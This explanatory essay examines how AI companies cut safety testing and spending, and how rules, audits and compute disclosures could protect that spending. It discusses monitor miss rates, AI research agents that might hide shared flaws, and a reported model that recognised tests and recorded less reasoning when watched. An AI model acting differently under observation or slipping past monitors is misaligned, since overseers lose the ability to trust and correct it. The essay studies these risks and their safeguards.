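In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much larger fall in testing time at OpenAI. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

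OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Whether that is right depends on how much faster the automated tests are. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* relays a source's account that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. Suppose testers take two months on average to find such a capability and, until they do, are equally likely to find it on any given day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance within a week would rise to 68%. They would have to work 26 times as fast to have the same chance in a week as in six months without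 automation.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the cut, because it counts calendar time rather than hours of work. A large team with automated tests can do a lot in a week, and OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models during development. But some steps are hard to speed up, such as following up a strange result or waiting for an outside expert. Time pressure also seems to have continued. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety employee, said in October 2026 that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

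Testing less often can sometimes make the tests better. Anthropic's original safety policy required a full assessment at least every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because teams on the shorter schedule had to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Anthropic also admitted that some of its recent evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or giving it several attempts. The change could cut the number of assessments by up to half, which would look like weaker testing to anyone who only counted them, even though each one could now be more thorough. However, a model could also improve for longer between assessments.

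### Narrower coverage

OpenAI had promised to test whether people could adapt its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons. These tests are expensive because testers have to build special datasets, fine-tune the model on them and hire outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run the tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

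Testers also evaluated checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. But if later training changed a model's behaviour, customers would be using a version that nobody had fully tested.

The company revised its Preparedness Framework in the same month. Critics said the revision had made testing for the risk of spreading disinformation and undermining democracy voluntary instead of mandatory (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. A company can therefore narrow its coverage by changing which harms it tests for, which version it tests or which models it thinks need a report.

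A check can weaken without its usual measures showing it. Suppose a company's models have ten failures in each of ten areas, and its tests cover all ten areas and catch 90% of the failures in each. If the company stops testing three areas, its tests catch 63 failures instead of 90 and miss 37 instead of 10. The testing team can still truthfully report that it catches 90% of failures in the areas it tests.

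Some narrowing of a safety standard is reasonable. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the standard was partly meant to address dangers involving large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around the model's filters than to obtain a stolen copy. But a narrower standard is also easier to meet, and Anthropic put the safeguards into effect that same month.

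### Weaker evidence

A company can keep running all its tests and still learn less from them. A model saturates a test when it does so well that its score no longer shows whether it is close to a dangerous level. By February 2026, Claude models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The company still had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, and METR found that this judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

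The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the probability was 1% or 49%.

Five participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote afterwards that they had been thinking of another threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

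Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could correct only answers that were mistakenly worrying. If two of the other 11 employees had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think the company put strong pressure on the five employees who gave worrying answers, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. This matters for release decisions, which have to be made before there is any evidence from public use.

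The survey was presumably cheap. If each employee spent two hours on it at $100 an hour, it would have cost $3,200, less than 1% of the $395,000 cost of the hypothetical set of eight-hour tasks described earlier. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen it to save money. Harder tests are scarce, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even METR's expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Anthropic (2026) explains that laboratory trials in biology take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in.

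Anthropic has acknowledged that concluding a model hasn't reached its threshold for AI research requires more subjective assessments than the company would like. It responded by writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so it was doing more safety work even as one of its central judgements came to depend on more subjective evidence. Some of the fixes METR suggested would cost very little, such as adding an answer like "<1% chance", wording the questions more neutrally and asking more people.

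### Looser rules after a bad result

A test protects nobody if the company can ignore the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, used to set a fairly firm consequence. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it couldn't show that it had the required safeguards for a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment in the first version as a pause in development and deployment.

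Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the promise to delay depend on what other companies are doing. Its promises cover "highly capable" models, which the policy currently defines as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

| Situation when safeguards fall short | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Restrict release and further scaling | Delay until the safety case is strong or the lead is gone |
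| All close rivals have strong safeguards | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | The same | No promise to delay |

In the last case, if comparisons with rivals play a major role in the decision to go ahead, Anthropic's risk report must get approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

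Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the risk from the whole industry. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. It adds that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous, governments acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

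A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the original policy.

I think Anthropic is right that a pause may not reduce total risk if a careless rival takes its place. But the new version removes the promise to delay in a close race, when safety is most likely to come under pressure. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. The old rule offered less protection than its wording suggests, since the company was able to rewrite it before it became expensive to follow.

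The change doesn't prove that Anthropic will be less cautious in practice. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and Anthropic did pause some training later in 2026. The new policy also requires regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The reports and reviews can expose a bad decision, but they don't prevent one the way a binding gate would.

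An earlier change affected resources more directly. Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The company replaced this and other specific figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from real attackers, because fixed methods can become outdated. Meeting the new requirement might take more than 1% of compute in some cases, but it is harder to check than a fixed percentage.

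Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. OpenAI presents this provision as a response to changes across the industry and still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

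These conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but several companies could each satisfy them and still create a large risk together. Suppose a careless developer causes a 10% yearly risk of a disaster. Ten other companies then loosen their safeguards, each adding an independent 1% risk that it considers small beside the existing 10%. The total yearly risk rises to almost 19%.

### When lower spending is a real saving

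A company that spends less on a check may simply have found a cheaper way to do it. To tell a saving from erosion, someone could compare the old and new versions of the check on three points besides cost:

- **Missed-failure rate:** the share of dangerous behaviour that the check fails to catch in the areas it covers.
- **Coverage:** the models, uses and kinds of harm that it examines.
- **Independence:** how free it is from the flaws of the system it examines and from pressure by people who want a particular result.

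When the cost falls, the saving is real if none of these gets worse. If any of them does, at least part of the saving comes from weaker protection. Anthropic's cheaper misuse classifiers come close to meeting this standard, although there is little evidence on missed failures. OpenAI's shorter testing might meet it on missed failures if the automated tests are good enough, but it fails on coverage if the company has stopped running the fine-tuning tests on new models.

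Independence is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's critical review of its risk report, but it could have vetoed the review's publication. An outside review that the company can veto is less independent than one it can't, even if both cost the same and reach the same conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, a company replaces a monitor that costs $10 million a year and misses 5% of dangerous actions with one that costs $1 million a year and misses 10%. If AI agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year, the number missed rises from 50 to 100, so the new monitor fails the test despite its lower price. The company saves $180,000 for each extra miss, so even on purely financial grounds, the change makes sense only if an average miss does less than $180,000 of harm.

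The company could still make a real saving with the cheaper technology by running two different monitors at $1 million each and stopping any action that either one flags. If the second caught half of what the first missed, together they would miss 5%, the same as the old monitor, for $2 million. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would miss only 1%. But if both relied on the same underlying model and had the same blind spots, they might still miss 10%. The extra false alarms would also add to the cost.

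The company also has to measure the missed-failure rate, which it can do by planting dangerous actions and counting how many get through. A small trial could easily mislead it. With 20 planted actions, the old monitor would miss one on average, and there is a 39% chance that the new one would miss no more than that. With 200, the old monitor would miss ten on average, and the chance that the new one would miss no more than ten falls to about 1%. The planted actions need to be as hard to spot as real ones, or both monitors will look better than they are.

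Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are harder to judge. They are AI agents that research how to make models behave as intended, so they produce methods rather than check a particular model. In their work, a missed failure is a wrong result that the company accepts or an unnoticed flaw in a method.

Suppose the agents produce 100 results at $500 each, and a person needs ten hours at $100 an hour to check each one. The agents cost $50,000 and the checking costs $100,000. If human researchers would have charged $1 million for equally reliable results, the company has saved $850,000. If it stopped checking, it would cut the $150,000 total by two-thirds and still have 100 results to report, but it would no longer know how many were wrong.

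Coverage could also shrink if agents replaced people. Agents are easiest to use on problems where a computer can score the answer, such as measuring how often a classifier catches a known attack. Attempts to work out whether a model is hiding its intentions are much harder to score. A company that judged its research by the number of results might gradually drop this kind of work, even if its safety budget stayed the same.

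The agents may also not be independent, because Claude would be helping to study and control other versions of Claude. If training had given them all the same flaw, the agents might overlook it or even hide it. To address a similar danger, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy says that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, those assessments should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

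Before moving human researchers to other work, Anthropic could give the agents and a group of people the same problems, some with known answers and some with planted errors, and compare what each group missed. If it adds the agents and keeps all its human researchers, it loses no coverage but spends more on safety.

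## How can a company protect safety spending from its own budget cuts?

A company that wants to keep its safety checks when money is tight has to protect them in advance. It can reserve chips for safety work, give someone the power to stop a release, or put money where its executives can't reach it. Someone can reverse nearly all of these arrangements, so their strength depends on who has that power and what the consequences of using it would be.

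### Setting aside chips

The simplest arrangement is to reserve a fixed share for safety. If a company reserves 10% of its research compute for safety and its research compute quadruples, the safety teams get four times as much too. OpenAI's 2023 pledge didn't work like that, because it covered only compute the company had already secured. But a fixed share doesn't protect safety spending when the total falls. A company that cuts its research compute by 30% also cuts its safety compute by 30%, even if just as many people are using its released models.

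The chief executive can usually drop a fixed share for safety at will. The only penalty is some bad press, and only if the company had published the figure. A vague public statement does little to deter a cut. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Outsiders would struggle to show that this had stopped being true, since 6% and 30% could both count as substantial.

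A precise figure is easier to check, but it gives managers a reason to hide a cut by relabeling other work as safety, as in the invented company's ledger. A minimum can also become a cap, because once the finance department has planned around 10%, a safety team that asks for 12% after an incident has to justify the increase. If the team gets more chips but can't hire anyone, it may use the chips to rerun old tests.

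A company can promise a minimum level of safety spending that rises as its models become more capable. *AI companies commitments* argues that companies that disagree about the risks can still make good commitments by tying them to warning signs. A manager who doubts that models will become dangerous gives up little by promising to spend more if they do.

The weak point is the capability test, because whoever runs it can delay it or dispute the result, and a large increase in the minimum gives them a strong reason to. If the minimum jumps from 15% to 25%, everything else loses about 12% of its compute. If it rises by one percentage point at a time, the other teams lose only a little over 1% at each step. The company should also base the minimum on the score it expects its next model to reach, because it needs to hire and train testers before that model is finished.

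Neither kind of minimum ensures that safety teams get chips when they need them. A company could provide its full 10% at weekends, or on its oldest hardware, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team. Reserving time on a cluster, a group of chips linked to work together, protects access on particular days. But the people who schedule jobs can override the reservation whenever a big training run is late, and they have little reason not to unless they must return the time. Requiring them to return two hours within a month for every hour they borrow would discourage this.

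Reserved chips can also sit idle. If a company reserves 500 chips for a 13-week quarter and the safety team uses them 60% of the time, about 437,000 chip-hours go unused. At the earlier shadow price of $10 per chip-hour, that is $4.4 million of lost work. The company can avoid most of this loss by lending the idle chips to other jobs that safety jobs can interrupt. A job that saves its progress every hour loses at most an hour's work when interrupted.

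### Charging each product for its safeguards

A company can also charge each product's budget for its runtime monitors. When a chatbot's traffic doubles, its monitoring bill doubles too, but the product's revenue covers it, so the safety team doesn't have to ask for a bigger budget.

Charging the cost of monitoring to a product's budget works badly if the product's manager also chooses the monitor. Choosing one at half the price improves the manager's results immediately, while the whole company bears the damage from a missed attack. It is safer for the safety team to set the standard and charge the cost to the product's budget. The head of finance could still excuse a struggling product from paying, but would then have to find the money elsewhere or accept weaker monitoring.

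If a company funds safety work by charging the products that use it, work without a customer isn't covered. Unreleased models have no sales to charge against, and interpretability research helps every product a little but isn't essential to any of them in a given quarter. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, which had no product to charge.

### Giving someone a veto

A release gate directly protects the decision about whether to launch, and it also indirectly protects the safety budget. If a launch needs the head of testing's signature, the product manager has a good reason to help that person get enough chips and staff.

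The chief executive or the board can overrule the veto, or the company can rewrite the rule. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, criticises Anthropic for narrowing its security standard in May 2025, just before the standard would have applied. He finds the justification dubious and says the timing suggests the company may have been breaking its policy before the change. He has no proof of this, and adds that other companies have made worse security commitments. But outsiders could rule out a breach only by trusting Anthropic, which is a weakness in the gate. A rule that changes to a gate can't apply to the next model would make this kind of override harder, because the company would have to delay the model or break the rule openly.

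Testers without a veto can only advise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The model had recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company's release rules have to specify in advance whether testers must find a model unsafe to stop its release, or whether being unable to tell is enough. Otherwise the company will settle the question a few days before launch, when delay costs most.

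A veto that nobody uses is hard to interpret. Product teams may fix problems early because they know a launch could be blocked, or the veto's holder may be afraid to use it. Suppose a company has ten launches a year and each has a 5% chance of deserving a veto. A reviewer who vetoes every launch that deserves it would still have a 60% chance of blocking nothing in a year, but only an 8% chance over five years. The company could spot a timid reviewer much sooner by keeping a log of delays, conditions and written objections.

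### Reporting to the board

A head of safety who reports to the chief executive may have nobody else to complain to when the chief executive cuts the budget. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 addresses this by calling for an independent board committee to receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The committee should also make sure that the company fixes the problems those teams and auditors find.

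A reporting line to a board committee helps safety warnings reach the directors, but it protects the safety budget only if they act on those warnings. They can ignore a warning with few immediate consequences for themselves, and the chief executive can influence which papers they see. The reporting line would be much stronger if the committee had to approve any cut to the safety budget and any dismissal of the head of safety. The independent authority proposed after the Columbia disaster would have had even more protection, because the shuttle programme wouldn't have controlled its funding.

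OpenAI gives its board committee more formal power than the accord requires. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company started out with nearly the same directors, so the people who could overrule the company had also been running it. There appears to be no public record of the committee blocking a release.

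Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by appointing directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to choose most of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, which would be hard while shareholders are divided but easy if most of them wanted to. The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It must also now approve some decisions to go ahead on the grounds that rivals have weaker safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have reported a case in which the Trust refused.

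Executives seem to have made most of Anthropic's known sacrifices for safety themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times, but again doubts that all of these choices were voluntary. Even if Amodei is right, the sacrifices are better evidence about the company's current leaders than about what the Trust would do under different ones.

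### Putting the money out of reach

An endowment protects money most strongly. If a company gives $500 million to a separate body, its managers can't take it back in the next budget round. By spending 5% a year, or $25 million, the body could employ about 60 researchers at $400,000 each. But the researchers would still need access to unreleased models, and probably to the company's chips, and the company could refuse both. An endowment therefore needs a contract that guarantees access.

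A large endowment may do little to protect a company's own safety checks. In early 2026 the OpenAI Foundation held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth more than $150 billion, and planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is less than 0.7% of the stake, but spending well at that scale is difficult. Coefficient Giving, a much older grantmaker, needed more than a decade to direct its first $4 billion. The Foundation's grants are also for charitable work, while OpenAI is supposed to pay for the safety of its own models, so the company could halve its testing budget without reducing the Foundation's funds.

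The Foundation's endowment also consists largely of OpenAI shares. If the share price crashed, the endowment would shrink just as the company was looking for savings. A body meant to protect safety work through a downturn should sell some of its shares in good years and buy other assets.

### A sample compute rule

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* recommends writing companies' safety commitments with "will" or "shall". Its author worked for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House accord says that its signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. The article argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could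 ever show that a company had broken such a promise.

A company could write a 10% minimum as follows.

| Clause | Wording | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Safety compute means evaluations, red-teaming, monitoring of our own research agents, and research mainly intended to find or prevent harmful behaviour. Work that helps safety and capability equally counts as capability. | Can managers reach 10% by relabelling ordinary research? |
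| Denominator | The total means all compute used for training, experiments and internal use of models. It excludes serving customers and idle chips. We will weight each chip-hour by the chip's computing power. | Is it 10% of research or of everything? Does an old chip count as much as a new one? |
| Period | Safety compute will make up at least 10% of the total in every calendar quarter. Any excess will not carry over. | Can the company leave most of the work until the final year? |
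| Access priority | Until safety jobs have used their 10%, they will start within 24 hours on the newest type of chip we use for research, interrupting other jobs if necessary. | Does an offer of chips at weekends count? |
| Breach | If we fall short, we will start no new large training run until we have made up the missing compute. Only the board's safety committee can grant an exception, in writing, for up to 30 days. | Does a shortfall have consequences, and who can excuse it? |

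The numerator leaves out monitors on customers' conversations because the denominator leaves out the chips that serve customers. If the numerator included them, a company could meet the minimum just by attracting more customers. Printing the definitions beside the result would also help prevent conflicting accounts like those Ghaffary and EconoTimes gave of Anthropic's figures.

Suppose the company uses a million weighted chip-hours in a quarter and only 80,000 go to safety. If the minimum is 10%, it owes another 20,000. At $10 each, that is $200,000, which a manager in a hurry might gladly pay. Being unable to start the next large training run would hurt much more, so managers would probably aim for 11% or 12% to leave a margin.

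The rule can't ensure that the safety work is any good or that the company has enough people to do it. A further clause could bar the company from leaving safety posts vacant for longer than other research posts, but the company could still fill them with inexperienced people.

### The proposal for 25%

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a much higher minimum. The post appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 19 November. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The proposed minimum would keep rising as models became more capable.

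The 25% is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing the damage from Chernobyl, which the post puts at $700 billion, with the damage from the 2026 hack of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which it puts at about $3 to 6 billion. Chernobyl's damage is about 156 times the middle of the Binance range, or 7.3 doublings. The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points, so 7.3 doublings equal about 36 points. Adding those to Astra's 169 gives 205.

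The size of the hack barely changes the threshold, which is 208 for a $3 billion hack and 203 for a $6 billion one. The assumption that danger doubles every 5 ECI points matters far more. If danger doubled every 10 points, the threshold would be 242, and if it doubled every 3, it would be 191. The 5-point figure comes from an older relationship between ECI scores and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

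The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem. Engineers and regulators decide what a reactor has to withstand, and the share spent on safety depends on what that costs. They don't start with a target such as 25%. Much of the money also goes into concrete and steel, which managers can't move to another project next quarter as they could with chips.

Even the nuclear percentage depends on which total cost is used. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites an official estimate of $7,821 per kilowatt to build a large new reactor, before financing costs. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $15,700 per kilowatt with everything included. Safety equipment that made up 25% of the first figure would be about 12% of the second. Pielke also blames much of the high cost of American nuclear plants on federal regulation that treats them more harshly than gas plants.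 If he is right, part of the share attributed to safety may reflect the expense of complying with rules rather than added protection.

The proposal also treats spending as a measure of safety. Anthropic cut the compute for its misuse classifiers by more than 96% without any apparent loss of protection. Under a 25% minimum, it would have had to use the freed compute for other safety work. That work could be useful, but the compute would be wasted if the company ran extra tests just to reach the minimum.

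AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a similar figure in a much stricter plan. As one option, it suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside users and at least 25% for safety work that others can see. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. With only the safety minimum, companies could use far more of their compute for capability research.

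If a company with Anthropic's July share of 6% moved to 25% of research compute, its other research would fall from 94% to 75% of the total. With compute growing fourfold a year, the earlier formula gives a lag of about 59 days. That would matter in a close race, but it is hardly a pause. ptd calls the demand "obviously, not enough". In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, AI outperforms top human experts at a score of about 210, only 5 points above 205. ptd mainly wants to set a precedent that companies might accept and could build on. 25% is a reasonable first demand for that purpose, but it isn't an estimate of how much safety work a model at 205 would need.

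### The case against ring-fencing

Protected money can keep funding a useless check. A team whose budget nobody can cut has little reason to admit that models have saturated its tests, and the money can't go to a newer, better method. Other teams may also stop worrying about safety because it has its own budget.

Nuclear regulation may be an example of protective rules outlasting the technology they were written for. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman as saying that it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He also said the agency didn't want to force new technologies into rules that no longer suited them. But the president had ordered the agency to rewrite its rules, and the proposal is meant to help increase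 the supply of nuclear power. It doesn't prove that every margin the agency wants to remove is unnecessary.

The best approach is to protect the total safety budget but let funding for individual checks change. Perhaps once a year, each team would have to show what its check had caught. Suppose someone plants 200 examples of dangerous behaviour. A $4 million check catches ten that every other check misses, and a $1 million check catches 30 such examples. The first costs $400,000 per unique catch and the second about $33,000, so the company should probably move some money from the first to the second. It should do this gradually, because another $1 million spent on the second check may catch much less, and the first may be the only check that covers a rare but terrible kind of failure.

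The people who run a check shouldn't plant the examples used to test it, since they could choose ones they know they will catch. If a check fails its review, its money should stay with safety unless the board's committee separately decides to reduce the total safety budget. If the money went back to the general budget, a manager looking for savings would want the check to fail, and testers would hide its weaknesses.

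The studies of airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants don't compare protected safety budgets with unprotected ones, so they can't establish how much ring-fencing helps. An AI company could learn something from a small trial in which a random half of its safety teams get reserved cluster time for six months and the rest request chips as usual. It could then compare how many planned tests each group finished before a release, and how many planted failures those tests found.

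## Can disclosure, audits and law keep safety spending in place?

A company's own rules protect safety spending only while the people who can change those rules want to keep them. Outsiders can discourage cuts by exposing or punishing them, but they have to find out about them first.

Outsiders struggle to check a company's claims about safety, even when the company wants to be believed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes steps Anthropic has taken to slow down, including moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries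 legal risk. The prospectus was therefore more convincing than the essay, but outsiders could not check the dates in either case.

### Checking how a company uses its chips

Dean and Larsen designed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, or VCAD, to let outsiders check claims like this. The company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. An entry for a research job would also point to its code and data, and to any AI agents or further jobs it launched. An entry for a customer's request would show whether the conversation is used for training.

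Links between jobs matter because a job's label can be misleading. If a job labeled "safety evaluation" launches 40 others that generate training data, the log should link it to those jobs and their output.

Next, the company would convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500 H100 hours. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and the company would estimate how much compute sat idle.

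The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it hadn't counted as capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and the company would have to list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

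The sample of 30 projects is a better safeguard than its size might suggest. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure but about 97% over six. However, the company writes the descriptions, so a reader might not recognise a mislabelled project.

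### What an error of 6% would hide

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of VCAD isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that had agreed to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives.

If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. An auditor could still tell it apart from a company using 66%. Safety work is harder to check because its share is small. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company that isn't slowing down, research with little effect on capability takes 4% of compute, which is less than the possible error. An auditor could therefore enforce a cap on capability research but fail to notice that a safety team had lost its chips.

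If the error is instead 6% of each category, the 4% figure would be off by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the problem would mostly disappear. Either way, an auditor who wanted to protect safety spending would do well to check the safety jobs directly, since there are far fewer of them.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two ways of cheating. A company could run capability research on compute outside its own log, for example by paying another firm to do the experiments, or it could describe capability research as something else. They recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they did neither, so that cheating would require a specific false statement.

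The log would also lack transcripts for some customers, because their contracts stop the AI company from keeping their conversations. The company could hide its own work by posing as one of these customers, unless the auditor had another way to identify who was using the chips.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is optimistic about verifying compute because operations per second, memory and the connections between machines are measurable. These measurements show how much computing happened, but checking a safety budget also requires knowing what the computing was for, which is harder to establish.

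Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California requires companies to publish, and later move it into financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for lying. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would also check it more carefully inside the company. This would help against employees who mislabel work without their leaders' knowledge, but much less against a chief executive who had decided to lie.

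### Capping capability research

Disclosure can expose a cut to safety spending but may not prevent it, so Dean and Larsen also propose capping the share of compute that goes to capability research. They use made-up percentages to illustrate a disclosure before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
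| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points of compute that capability work gives up, 32 go to customers. The classifiers' share nearly triples, but so does the amount of use they have to screen, so each unit of use gets only about a tenth more screening. Safety research gains more, if it gets most of the "other research" line. But a cap alone doesn't require a company to give any of this compute to safety. The company could give all 46 points to customers, who pay for the compute they use.

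To protect safety spending, a cap therefore needs a minimum for safety as well. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government measure what the leading models can do and adjust such minimums as the models improve. Some of the tests would be private, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

In the November version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems improve their own successors very quickly. The formula used earlier for a larger safety share gives a similar answer. If capability work falls from 66% of compute to 15% and total compute grows fourfold a year, the lag is

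t = ln(66/15) / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years

or about 13 months. With threefold growth it is 16 months.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the formula measures how far a company falls behind its old path, while Dean and Larsen are predicting the date of a particular event. If half of progress came from something other than compute, the delay would be about six months, and shorter still if companies evaded the cap. Selling more compute to customers would also fund more chips, which could shorten the delay further. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use the time to prepare stronger rules.

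Other writers would make a cap conditional or more gradual. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. A company would face pressure to move resources elsewhere only if it crossed a threshold. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it. Suppose a chip-hour costs $3 and the tax adds $5. A company would still run an experiment worth $10 per chip-hour but would drop one worth $6. If the tax covered safety research, it would discourage that too, so the same arguments about how to classify research would recur.

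OpenAI has proposed measuring the pace of AI by its results instead of its inputs. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Such figures could show whether a company had slowed down, but they might not change if its safety team lost half its staff.

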